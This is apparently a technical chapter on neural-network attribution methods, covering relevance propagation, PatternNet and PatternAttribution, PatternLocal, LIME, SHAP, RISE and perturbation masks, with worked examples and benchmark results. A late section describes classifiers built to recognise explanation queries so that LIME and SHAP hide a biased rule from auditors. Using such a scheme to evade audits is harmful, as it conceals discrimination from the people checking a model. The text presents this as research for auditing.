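Programs never carry out the full procedure. They assume that each neuron's relevance equals its output times a positive constant, which lets them reuse the formulas for a single layer without computing a root. This shortcut does not guarantee that the implied root points lie in the right region. Sixt and Landgraf calculated these points for 1,000 random inputs to a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and no positive biases. With the γ-rule and γ = 1, the gradient at the root matched the gradient at the input in only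 38.7% of cases. The theory requires 100%, because points in the same region have the same gradient. Points in different regions can also have matching gradients, so the share of roots in the right region could be lower than 38.7%. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was identical at the root and the input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output. The other rules also produced matching gradients in fewer than 100% of cases.

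One small, untrained network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the roots are wrong in a trained classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because they have more regions. Smooth activation functions would remove the boundaries between regions, but each layer would add a higher derivative to the formula, and nobody knows how a long chain of these derivatives would behave.

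A particular relevance map may still be correct, but its derivation doesn't establish that, so the map has to be tested. The choice of rule also needs a basis other than the derivation. A 2019 overview by several of LRP's inventors recommends choosing by inspecting the network's layers and asking the user "what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". This is sensible advice for making a readable picture, but it invites the confirmation bias that Adebayo and colleagues warned about.

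## Estimating the signal direction from data

Relevance propagation can divide a neuron's output among its inputs in many ways, and its theory does not determine which one to use. Kindermans and colleagues proposed using data to choose. They kept the backward pass, but first used a large sample of images to estimate which part of each neuron's input is signal.

For one neuron, let $x$ be the list of numbers it receives from the layer below, $w$ its weights, and $y = w \cdot x$ its weighted sum before the ReLU. The input is the sum of a signal $s$ and a distractor $d$. If training has succeeded, then

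$$w \cdot s = y, \qquad w \cdot d = 0 .$$

Nearly any direction satisfies these conditions once it is scaled to the right length, so we need another criterion to identify the signal. In the two-pixel model with the glare, the input (2.5, 2) gives an output of 0.5, and the possible signals include (0.5, 0), (0, −0.5) and (1, 0.5).

### Measuring what an estimate leaves out

Whatever remains after subtracting the signal should be distractor, and the distractor should carry no information about $y$. Kindermans and colleagues turned this into a quality measure for any estimate $S(x)$ of the signal:

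$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v \,\mathrm{corr}\bigl(y,\; v \cdot (x - S(x))\bigr).$$

Calculating $\rho$ requires training a linear model, with weights $v$, to predict the neuron's output from the remainder. $\rho$ is 1 if the best such model cannot predict the output at all, and 0 if it predicts the output perfectly.

Suppose the quantity $y$ and the glare $e$ in the two-pixel model vary independently with equal variance, and we estimate the signal as $(0, -y)$. The remainder is then $(y + e,\, y + e)$. Applying the neuron's weights to this remainder gives zero, but applying other weights partly recovers $y$. The result has a correlation of 0.71 with $y$, so the quality of the estimate is $1 - 0.71 = 0.29$.

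The measure penalizes an estimate for leaving signal out, but not for including distractor. An estimate that counts the whole input as signal therefore always scores well, because it leaves nothing from which to predict the output. Restricting the form of the estimate prevents this. Kindermans and colleagues mostly consider estimates of the form $a\,y$, a fixed direction multiplied by the neuron's output, which can't include a distractor that varies independently of $y$.

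### Four estimates of the signal

"Learning how to explain neural networks: PatternNet and PatternAttribution" compares four estimates of the signal, two of which are implicit in older methods. Gradient times input and the z-rule treat the whole input as signal, while DeconvNet and guided backpropagation assume that the signal lies along the filter $w$.

The third, the linear pattern, follows from the quality measure. The best possible score requires that the remainder have no covariance with the output. Haufe and colleagues had derived their correction for linear models from the same requirement, so for an estimate of the form $a\,y$ the solution is again

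$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, y)}{\mathrm{var}(y)} ,$$

now calculated separately for every neuron in a network.

The fourth estimate accounts for the ReLU. Because the ReLU turns negative sums into zero, the neuron needs to cancel distractors accurately only when its sum is positive, and the distractors may differ when the sum is negative. Suppose a neuron still subtracts the second pixel from the first, but positive quantities appear in the first pixel and negative ones appear in the second with their sign reversed. The signal then lies along (1, 0) when the neuron is active and along (0, −1) when it is inactive. If positive and negative quantities are equally common and equally large, the linear pattern averages the two directions and gives (0.5, −0.5), which is wrong in both cases.

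Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate one pattern for each case. With $\mathbb{E}_+$ for an average over the inputs that activate the neuron and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over all inputs, the pattern for an active neuron is

$$a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[x y] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w \cdot \bigl(\mathbb{E}_+[x y] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]\bigr)} .$$

The numerator is the active inputs' contribution to the covariance of $x$ and $y$, and the denominator scales the pattern so that $w \cdot a_+ = 1$. In the example, the formula correctly gives (1, 0).

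The table shows all four estimates for the original two-pixel model and the input (2.5, 2), again with equal variances. The attribution is the estimated signal multiplied by the weights, entry by entry.

| Estimate | Signal | Remainder | Quality | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | (2.5, 2) | (0, 0) | Not defined | (2.5, −2) |
| Filter | (0.25, −0.25) | (2.25, 2.25) | 0.55 | (0.25, 0.25) |
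| Linear pattern | (0.5, 0) | (2, 2) | 1 | (0.5, 0) |
| Two-part pattern | (0.5, 0) | (2, 2) | 1 | (0.5, 0) |

The last two agree because in this model the signal lies in the same direction whether the output is positive or negative.

### Replacing the weights in the backward pass

PatternNet and PatternAttribution apply these estimates to a whole network. Let $A_l$ be the matrix whose rows are the patterns $a_+$ of the neurons in layer $l$. Where the gradient multiplies by $W_l^T M_l$, the two methods multiply by

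$$\text{PatternNet: } A_l^T M_l, \qquad \text{PatternAttribution: } (W_l \odot A_l)^T M_l .$$

PatternNet is meant to produce the signal as an image in the original colours. PatternAttribution produces a heat map of how much each part of the signal contributed. In the code published with *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019), PatternAttribution extends PatternNet and changes only the parameters of the backward pass.

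The rule for PatternAttribution comes from deep Taylor decomposition, in which a neuron with relevance $R$ passes down

$$\frac{w \odot (x - \tilde x)}{w \cdot x}\, R ,$$

where $\tilde x$ is the root point. Choosing a root point amounts to guessing the distractor, since $x - \tilde x$ is then the estimated signal. If that signal is $a_+ (w \cdot x)$, the weighted sum cancels and leaves $w \odot a_+$ times the relevance.

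For example, removing the second hidden neuron from the small "cat" network leaves the logit $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. If the pixels contain a quantity and glare as before, the input (2, 1) has a quantity of 1, a glare of 1 and a logit of 3. The pattern of the hidden neuron is (1, 0), and the pattern of the logit is 1/3, because the logit's only weight is 3.

| Method | Start | Hidden neuron | Pixels |
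|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | (3, −3) |
| PatternNet | 3 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| PatternAttribution | 3 | 3 | (3, 0) |

PatternNet recovers the signal exactly, and PatternAttribution assigns the whole logit to the first pixel.

The patterns are the same for every image. As with the gradient, an image affects the backward pass only through the logit at the start, which neurons are active, and which positions have the largest values in the pooling layers. In a linear model, only the logit varies between images, so their maps differ only in scale and sign. This explains why Wilming and colleagues found that the single-image maps of both methods hardly differed from the map for the whole dataset.

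### Results on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues estimated patterns for VGG-16 from half of the ImageNet training images, which took three to four hours on four GPUs. They trained the linear models for the quality measure on the other half, which took about a day per type of estimate. They used another 50,000 images for all testing.

The filter direction captured some of the signal in the first layer but did little better than a random direction in higher layers. This is the experiment's most informative result, because DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both rely on the filter being close to the signal. It also suggests that neurons in a real network have to cancel structured distractors, not just independent noise.

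The learned patterns did much better at every layer. This is less surprising because Kindermans and colleagues derived them from the condition for a perfect score, though the test images were new. The linear and two-part patterns did about equally well in all but one of the convolutional layers. The two-part pattern did best in the fully connected layers, where the linear pattern left considerable correlation in the remainder. The linear pattern is derived to leave no covariance with the weighted sum over all inputs, so this correlation presumably arises from how the ReLU separates positive sums from negative ones.

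A second experiment tested whole heat maps. They divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, added up the scores in each patch, and replaced the 100 highest-scoring patches one at a time with their average colour. This covers about 16% of the image. From the slowest to the fastest fall in the probability of the predicted class, where faster is better, the order was:

1. patches in random order
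2. linear pattern
3. filter
4. whole input
5. two-part pattern, by a large margin.

The linear pattern produced worse heat maps than the filter, which is surprising given its good scores on the quality measure. In the convolutional layers, it had captured the signal far better than the filter and about as well as the two-part pattern. However, the quality measure evaluates each neuron separately, while a heat map combines thousands of neurons over many layers, so a good estimate of what each neuron detects does not guarantee a good heat map for the network. Part of the reason for the poor heat maps may be that the backward pass starts in the fully connected layers, so errors there affect every layer below.

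The two-part pattern's success is evidence that its maps find pixels that matter to the classifier, but weaker evidence that they explain why the classifier chose a particular class. Guided backpropagation also did well when Binder and colleagues blurred the pixels it highlighted, even though its maps barely depend on the class. PatternNet's pictures look close to the original photograph, which Kindermans and colleagues count in its favour, but this is weak evidence because guided backpropagation can copy a photograph even with random weights.

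### Patterns that point the same way

PatternNet and PatternAttribution were among the methods whose maps converged in the experiments by Sixt and colleagues. PatternNet was one of the fastest, and PatternAttribution converged more slowly but exponentially. The rank-1 theorem does not cover them, because it requires matrices without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues instead trace PatternNet's convergence to the formula for the pattern, which multiplies a neuron's filter by the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs and rescales the result. This is one step of power iteration, a standard procedure for finding the direction that a matrix stretches most, which for a covariance matrix is the direction in which the data vary most. One step moves the patterns of all the neurons in a layer closer to the line along that direction, but not all the way to it.

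(In applying the formula, Sixt and colleagues use the average of $y$ over active inputs where Kindermans and colleagues use the average over all inputs. Their version adds a multiple of the neuron's average active input to the numerator. After a ReLU layer no input is negative, so these averages probably resemble one another, which would make the patterns more alike.)

Suppose a layer receives two uncorrelated inputs: the amount of fur in the picture, with a variance of 9, and the pointedness of the ears, with a variance of 1. The "cat" neuron adds them, with the filter (1, 1), and the "dog" neuron subtracts pointedness from fur, with the filter (1, −1). The filters are perpendicular, but the patterns, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), are only 13 degrees apart.

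A layer's pattern matrix stretches some directions more than others. Sixt and colleagues measured this effect in VGG-16 as the ratio of the largest stretch to the second largest. The ratio is 9 in the example with fur and ears, and it was above 6 for almost all of VGG-16's layers. If the directions that successive layers stretch most align, these ratios multiply, so a few layers are enough to make the other directions negligible.

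They could not prove convergence for PatternAttribution, which multiplies patterns by weights entry by entry. They found that its matrices favour one direction much more strongly than the plain weights do, and that in some layers combining neighbouring layers strengthens this preference. These measurements come from a single set of patterns, but the consequence was also visible in a map. When they replaced VGG-16's last layer with random weights, the PatternAttribution map switched sign but otherwise looked the same, as z⁺ maps sometimes did.

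Sixt and colleagues concede that convergence may even be desirable for PatternNet, which is supposed to find the signal. In the example, when the output of either the "cat" or the "dog" neuron rises, the picture usually contains more fur, so fur is most of what varies with the output. Both patterns therefore correctly show what their neurons detect.

But fur doesn't affect the choice between the two classes, because the "cat" output minus the "dog" output is twice the pointedness of the ears. PatternAttribution does even worse here than PatternNet, because multiplying each pattern by its filter gives (0.9, 0.1) for both classes. The user would see the same map for "cat" and for "dog", dominated by fur.

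With a single layer, computing a pattern for the difference between the two outputs solves the problem. The difference has filter (0, 2) and pattern (0, 0.5), which correctly picks out the ears. In a deep network, this result would still have to pass through all the lower layers, whose patterns also lean toward common directions.

### Non-linear tasks with a known answer

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested PatternNet, PatternAttribution and 14 other methods on images in which the location of the class information is known. The 64-by-64-pixel images contain a T, an L or both on a noisy background. In the linear task, a T at the top left indicates one class and an L at the bottom right indicates the other. In the XOR task, both shapes are always present, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they differ from the background in the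 same direction. In the rigid task, a single T or L appears anywhere in the image, at any of four rotations. Smoothing the background noise correlates neighbouring pixels, so background pixels can act as suppressor variables.

Both pattern methods did well on the linear task and were the best methods on XOR. They did less well on most of the other non-linear tasks, and worst when the shapes moved. Clark and colleagues explain that the methods tend to reproduce the shapes of both classes at once, which is the right answer on XOR. A pattern estimated over the whole dataset can describe a shape that stays in one place, but it does little to locate a shape that moves. In the rigid task with a smoothed background, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the explanation methods, although the shapes stood out unusually clearly there.

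Another possible remedy is to remove the correlations from the input before training, so that the weights and the pattern of a linear model coincide. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests such transformations on images with correlated backgrounds. But each transformed feature generally mixes several of the original pixels, so its score does not correspond exactly to any single pixel.

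### Correcting a local approximation

PatternLocal, from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, does away with the layer-by-layer backward pass and corrects the network's behaviour around one image. It starts from a linear model that imitates the network near that image. Such a model can come from the gradient or from LIME, a black-box method that fits it to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. PatternLocal then takes real training images, gives more weight to those near the image in question, and applies the covariance formula to them:

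$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_\Pi(x, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{var}_\Pi(\tilde y) + \lambda}, \qquad \tilde y = w \cdot x .$$

Here $w$ contains the weights of the linear imitation, $\tilde y$ is its output, $\Pi$ denotes the weighting by nearness, and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the result stable when few images are near. The formula uses $\tilde y$ instead of the true label because a pattern based on the label would describe the task, not the model.

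The paper illustrates the method with three features that contain two hidden quantities and a disturbance:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d .$$

The class is the sign of $s_1 s_2$, and the best classifier uses the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, where $x_3$ is a suppressor. With $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = 0.5$ and $d = 1$, the gradient of this product is (0.5, 2, 1.5), so the suppressor gets a large score. PatternLocal gives a multiple of (0.5, 2, 0), so the suppressor gets a score of zero.

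The paper presents this result as holding for any neighbourhood that treats all directions alike, but its proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and those within a narrower neighbourhood are different. If all three hidden variables have a variance of 1 and the neighbourhood is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the result is proportional to (0.38, 0.88, 0.25), so the suppressor again gets a nonzero score. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the result approaches the gradient. In the paper's simulation the suppressor's score was almost zero, as one would expect from a wide neighbourhood. The user has to compromise, because widening the neighbourhood removes suppressors but makes the result follow the network less closely.

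On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods in the XOR and rigid tasks, except that edge detectors matched or beat it when the shapes moved over a smoothed background. The best evidence that the correction works for the intended reason comes from a further test on XOR. As the share of correlated noise increased step by step, every other method got worse, while PatternLocal stayed about the same.

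The XOR task also shows a problem with the statistical association property, the standard behind the benchmark. Each shape is bright or dark equally often in both classes, so no single pixel is statistically associated with the class, and none would count as important by that standard. The benchmark counts the shapes' pixels as important anyway, because of how Clark and colleagues constructed the images. Martin and Haufe concede this problem for features that are informative only in combination.

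The second benchmark consists of 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions, which a network has to classify as compact or irregular. Here PatternLocal and LIME scored groups of neighbouring pixels instead of single pixels. The table gives the distance that the map's scores would have to move to coincide with the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image. It also gives the share of the total score that lies outside the lesions. Lower is better for both. The last two columns count only scores above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

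| Method | Distance, all scores | Share outside, all scores | Distance, top scores | Share outside, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Edge detector (Laplace) | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

When all scores count, PatternLocal does worse than the gradient methods and even the edge detector. It has the shortest distance only after the cut at 0.9. Even then, Integrated Gradients puts less of its score outside the lesions, though the results for Integrated Gradients vary greatly from scan to scan. The paper justifies the cut by arguing that people look only at the most important regions, which is reasonable. But the results do not support its claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing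 methods on both benchmarks. They do show that PatternLocal clearly improves on LIME once the weak scores are removed.

The comparison also favours methods with many settings. PatternLocal had four to adjust, while the gradient, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation had none. For each task, the researchers chose the settings that brought the maps closest to the known answer on a separate set of images. Settings can't be tuned this way on a real scan, because the correct answer isn't known.

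PatternLocal also needs enough representative training images near the one it explains, and it assumes that a given position shows roughly the same thing in all of them. Brain scans come close to meeting this assumption because they show the same organ from the same angle. The paper acknowledges that the assumption may fail for ordinary photographs, where a cat can be anywhere in the picture.

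## Explaining a model only by querying it

Black-box methods need no backward rule, so they work on decision trees as well as neural networks. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Propagation-based explanations*, point out that these methods can also handle discrete features, for which the small change that defines a gradient is meaningless.

A model with two features is enough to show how the main methods differ. Suppose a network's score for "cat" depends only on whether the animal's ears and whiskers are visible:

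$$f(a, b) = 2a + b + 3ab ,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the ears are visible and 0 if not, and $b$ does the same for the whiskers. The score is 0 with neither, 2 with the ears alone, 1 with the whiskers alone and 6 with both. Three of the six points come from an interaction, because they appear only when the ears and the whiskers are visible together. Nothing in the model settles how to divide those three points.

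### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion hides one part of the input at a time and records how far the output falls. Hiding the ears lowers the output from 6 to 1, so the ears get 5. Hiding the whiskers lowers it to 2, so they get 4. These scores add up to 9, which is more than the original output of 6, because each includes all three points from the interaction between ears and whiskers. When two features duplicate each other, the scores are too low instead, because hiding either one leaves the output unchanged and both get zero.

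For photographs, a square slides across the image and the model runs once for each position. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a 64-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time. If the square stays inside a 224 by 224 pixel image, it has 21 positions in each direction, or 441 in all.

LIME hides several parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure with four steps:

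1. Divide the image into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Grey out a random selection of patches, run the model and record its output. Repeat this many times.
3. Give each altered image a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the list of visible patches, and limit it to a small number of patches so that a person can read it.

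If $z$ lists the visible patches of an altered image, $f(z)$ is the network's output on it and $D$ is its distance from the original, the fit minimizes

$$\sum_z e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z\bigr)^2 .$$

The fitted weights $w$ are the explanation, and $\sigma$ determines how quickly distant images stop counting.

Suppose LIME queries each of the four combinations for the cat once and halves an image's weight for each hidden feature. The best linear fit (with a constant term) then gives the ears 4 and the whiskers 3. Equal weights for all four images would give 3.5 and 2.5. If the weights fall off very steeply, the results approach 5 and 4, the same as occlusion. The user's choice of $\sigma$ therefore determines how much of the interaction is credited to each feature, even for the same model.

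The linear model is an approximation. With the halved weights, it predicts 5.67 for the original picture, but the true score is 6. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this error and showing it to the user. They also admit that the patches cannot express every reason for a decision. If a model classifies sepia photographs as "retro", no list of visible and hidden patches will reveal that the sepia tone is the reason.

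LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. LIME's precise scores hardly matter here, since anyone can check this finding by deleting the word and running the classifier again.

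### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper on dividing the winnings of a game among its players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $p$ features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p - |S| - 1)!}{p!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

This is the average change in the output when feature $j$ appears, taken over all the orders in which the features could appear. The cat's two features can appear in two orders. If the ears come first they add 2, and if they come second they add 6 − 1 = 5, so their Shapley value is 3.5. The whiskers add 1 or 4, so their value is 2.5. The two values add up to 6, as completeness requires, and each feature gets half of the interaction.

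The exact calculation needs the model's output for every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each new feature. Ten features have 1,024 sets, and an image divided into a 7-by-7 grid, with each cell as a feature, has about 563 trillion.

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with the same kind of linear fit that LIME uses. It only changes the weights. A query with the features in $S$ visible gets the weight

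$$\frac{p - 1}{\binom{p}{|S|}\,|S|\,(p - |S|)} .$$

The weight is infinite when all the features or none are visible, so the fit has to match those two outputs exactly. With these weights, the best linear fit over all sets gives the Shapley values. For the cat, the two numbers must add up to 6 and be as close as possible to the single-feature outputs, 2 and 1. The solution is again 3.5 and 2.5, each 1.5 too high. In practice, the program queries the model on a random sample of sets instead of all of them.

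With four features, KernelSHAP gives a set of one or three features a weight of 0.25 and a set of two a weight of 0.125. It therefore gives heavy weight to nearly empty inputs, while LIME gives heavy weight to inputs close to the original. Sarpong and Commey remark that comparing heat maps would not reveal that such methods are related.

### Random masks

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, fits no model at all. It draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells, makes each cell visible or dark with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random number of pixels. It multiplies the image by this mask and runs the network. After $N$ masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$, the score of a pixel $\lambda$ is

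$$\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda).$$

The grid is coarse because switching single pixels on and off can make a network's output change erratically, and because masking individual pixels would allow far too many possible masks to sample well.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the soft edges of the masks, this score is the average output when the pixel is visible. For the cat's ears the average is (2 + 6)/2 = 4, and for the whiskers it is 3.5. A background patch that the model ignores gets 2.25, the average over all four combinations. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only relative to the other scores in the same map.

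| Method | Ears | Whiskers | Ignored background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| LIME (weight halved for each hidden feature) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| RISE | 4 | 3.5 | 2.25 |

All four rows use the same model and the same way of hiding features. They differ only in which combinations the method tries and how it weights them.

Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE to examine a ResNet-50 that detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suspect that the training data contained few black sheep. They also ran a deletion test on ImageNet, which measures the area under the curve of class probability as pixels are removed. A lower area is better, and on ResNet-50 RISE scored 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for occlusion.

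That comparison gives RISE two advantages. RISE ran the network 8,000 times for each image, while LIME ran it 1,000 times and the sliding square fewer still. The test also removes pixels by setting them to zero, as RISE does when it builds its map. The pointing game doesn't give RISE this second advantage. In that test, RISE reached 87.3% with VGG-16 on one dataset, compared with 80.0% for contrastive excitation backpropagation. With ResNet-50, however, a method that uses the network's last feature maps did slightly better than RISE.

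### A mask found with gradients

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for one good mask instead of averaging over thousands of random ones. In their deletion game, the aim is to remove as little of the image as possible while making the score for the class fall as far as possible. Each pixel of the mask $m$ has a value between 1 (keep) and 0 (replace, usually with a blurred copy), and the best mask minimizes

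$$\lambda\,\|1 - m\|_1 + f_c\bigl(\Phi(x; m)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi(x; m)$ is the altered image, $f_c$ is the probability of the class and $\lambda$ is the price of removing a pixel. A companion version, the preservation game, looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high.

With a penalty of 2 for each feature of the cat, removing only the ears gives the lowest total in the deletion game. The penalty of 2 plus the remaining score of 1 makes 3, whereas removing both features gives 4. In the preservation game, the same penalty makes it best to keep both features. Fong and Vedaldi call some of the parts that their masks find, such as the face of a Pekingese, minimally sufficient. The deletion game cannot establish that, because the ears are the best feature to remove but score only 2 out of 6 on their own.

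As with any black-box method, the explanation is a claim about what happens when the input changes, but the search for it uses backpropagation. The mask has 28 by 28 cells, so even if each cell were only on or off, there would be $2^{784}$ settings to try. The method instead computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the mask and improves all the cells together, in 300 steps. Unlike LIME and RISE, it therefore needs a differentiable model and access to the model's gradients.

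The gradient plays a much smaller role here than in a saliency map, because it only guides the search for a mask. If it guides the search badly, the resulting mask is poor, and a forward run will show that the score has not fallen much. Fong and Vedaldi used a forward run to check a map from contrastive excitation backpropagation, which had highlighted the back bumper of a truck. When they blurred the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

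A search this powerful can also exploit the network's quirks. Some of the early masks had swirls along the rim of a cup, and one added sharp shapes to the sky instead of covering the pole that the network was supposed to have recognized. These masks lowered the score by confusing the network, so they don't show what it had relied on. Fong and Vedaldi therefore use a coarse mask, penalize abrupt changes within it, and require it to keep lowering the score when the image shifts by a few pixels.

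### The number of queries

In *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021) call the number of possible combinations the main challenge for attribution. Every practical method tries only some of them. The table gives the settings researchers have used for one explanation.

| Method | Runs of the model | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, plus a backward pass | Any differentiable network |
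| Meaningful perturbation | 300, each with a backward pass | Fong and Vedaldi |
| Occlusion | 441 | Petsiuk and colleagues |
| LIME | 1,000 | Petsiuk and colleagues, photographs |
| LIME | 5,000 | Ribeiro and colleagues, timing test |
| RISE | 4,000 | VGG-16 |
| RISE | 8,000 | ResNet-50 |

SHAP can require more model evaluations, because it usually replaces a feature's value with values from other records in the data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) averaged over 500 sets of features and 100 replacement records for tables with around ten features, so one explanation took 50,000 evaluations.

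The time this takes depends on the model. In 2016, explaining a forest of 1,000 decision trees with LIME took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one decision of the Inception network took about ten minutes. Faster hardware and running queries in parallel shorten the wait, but they don't reduce the number of queries. According to Covert and Lee, SHAP was ubiquitous for tabular data by 2022, while image researchers mostly used gradient methods because removal-based methods were too slow.

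For a language model, the simplest procedure is to delete one piece of the text at a time and measure how the probability of the original answer changes. Testing each word of a 1,000-word document takes 1,001 runs, including one on the full text. Testing 20 paragraphs instead takes 21 runs, but doesn't show which sentence mattered. Exact Shapley values for those 20 paragraphs would take more than a million runs. Random masks can also explain generated text. Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to an image-captioning model and measured how hiding parts of the picture changed the probability of the next word. The maps for "horse" and "carriage" in one caption show which part of the picture supported each word.

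### What to put in place of a removed feature

A classifier needs a complete image, so a method that removes part of the image has to put something else there, and the replacement may itself affect the output. A grey patch still carries information, because objects in photographs can be grey. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that a network may take an oval region on a plain background for a balloon.

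*Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows how altering an image can distort an explanation. VGG-19 identified a bird as a ptarmigan with a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the bird with random values from a bell curve lowered this to 0.19, but doing the same to part of the background lowered it to 0.16. A map based on these two queries would rate that part of the background as more important than the part of the bird. Yi and colleagues attribute this to how unusual the altered images are, a problem that also affects deletion tests.

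Blurring looks more natural but may remove too little. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can usually fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

Yi and colleagues replace each patch with plausible alternatives. They trained a second network, PatchSampler, on the classifier's training images to generate patches of 8 by 8 pixels that fit the surrounding area. They then average the classifier's output over several such patches:

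$$p(c \mid x_{\text{rest}}) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} p\bigl(c \mid x_{\text{rest}}, \tilde x^{(n)}\bigr),$$

where $c$ is the class, $x_{\text{rest}}$ is the image without the patch and $\tilde x^{(n)}$ is a generated patch. The score is the logarithm of the original probability divided by this average. With realistic patches, changing the background of the bird picture made little difference, and the map picked out the bird. In a photograph of a parachute that VGG-19 took for a balloon, the orange fabric counted for "balloon" and the ropes counted against it.

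With this solution, the patch size matters a great deal. A single pixel is so easy to predict from its neighbours that its replacements look almost the same as the original, so its score is close to zero however important the object is. A large patch is harder to predict but gives a coarser map. Yi and colleagues chose patches of 8 by 8 pixels and note that the best size varies from image to image. RISE has a similar difficulty with objects of different sizes. Realistic replacement also needs more queries. A 224-by-224 image has 784 non-overlapping patches of this size, so trying ten alternatives for each would take 7,840 runs. The method also needs training images, so it no longer works by querying alone.

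Replacing missing features with realistic values also changes what the scores measure. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and postcode tracks income perfectly. The model's average output is 0, and its output for one high-income applicant is 1. If SHAP replaces each missing feature independently, income gets 1 and postcode gets 0. If it keeps the combinations realistic, each gets 0.5, because the postcode reveals the income. Sarpong and Commey call these the interventional and the conditional value, and note that they agree in general only when the features are independent. The interventional value describes the model correctly, but computing it may involve querying the model on people who could not exist. The conditional value avoids such people but gives credit to a feature the model ignores. Both versions still have the problem of giving suppressor variables nonzero scores.

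### A classifier that recognizes artificial inputs

Artificial inputs also make deliberate deception possible. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that discriminate in real cases but look harmless when LIME or SHAP explains them. Each classifier combines a biased rule based on an attribute such as race with a harmless rule based on an irrelevant feature. A third component, trained to distinguish real records from the altered ones that the explanation methods produce, applies the biased rule only to records it classifies as real.

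The classifier applies a biased rule to real people and a harmless rule to inputs that look artificial. Nearly all of the explanation method's queries look artificial, so the explanation mostly describes the harmless rule.

Completeness offers little protection. One of SHAP's queries is the unaltered record, so the scores must add up to the real, biased decision minus the average output. If the detector catches all the other queries, the gap between the biased and harmless outputs enters the Shapley formula only when the last feature is added, and each of the $p$ features is last equally often. With ten features, race and every other feature each get a tenth of the gap.

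An auditor can make the queries harder to recognize by drawing replacements from a model of the real data, as Yi and colleagues do for image patches. This depends on how good the generator is, and a dishonest owner could train a new detector to recognize the better imitations. An auditor can avoid this problem by using only real records and comparing the decisions for people who differ in race but are otherwise alike. This takes many records, and some people may have no close match.

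Backward methods can also be manipulated. Sarpong and Commey cite several demonstrations that someone can change attribution maps almost arbitrarily while barely affecting the predictions.

### Different models with the same score

Even with an honest model, a sensible baseline and unlimited queries, a score may not answer the user's question. Suppose an applicant has an income of 2, in some unit, and wants to know whether earning up to 0.5 more would improve the model's output. The baseline is an income of 0. Three possible models are

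$$\begin{aligned} f_{\text{rising}}(x) &= 2 - \tfrac{1}{3}x + \tfrac{4}{3}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1.5), \\ f_{\text{falling}}(x) &= 2 + \tfrac{1}{3}x - \tfrac{4}{3}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1.5), \\ f_{\text{flat}}(x) &= 2 . \end{aligned}$$

| Model | Output at 0 | At 1.5 | At 2 | At 2.5 | Score of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Falling | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Flat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

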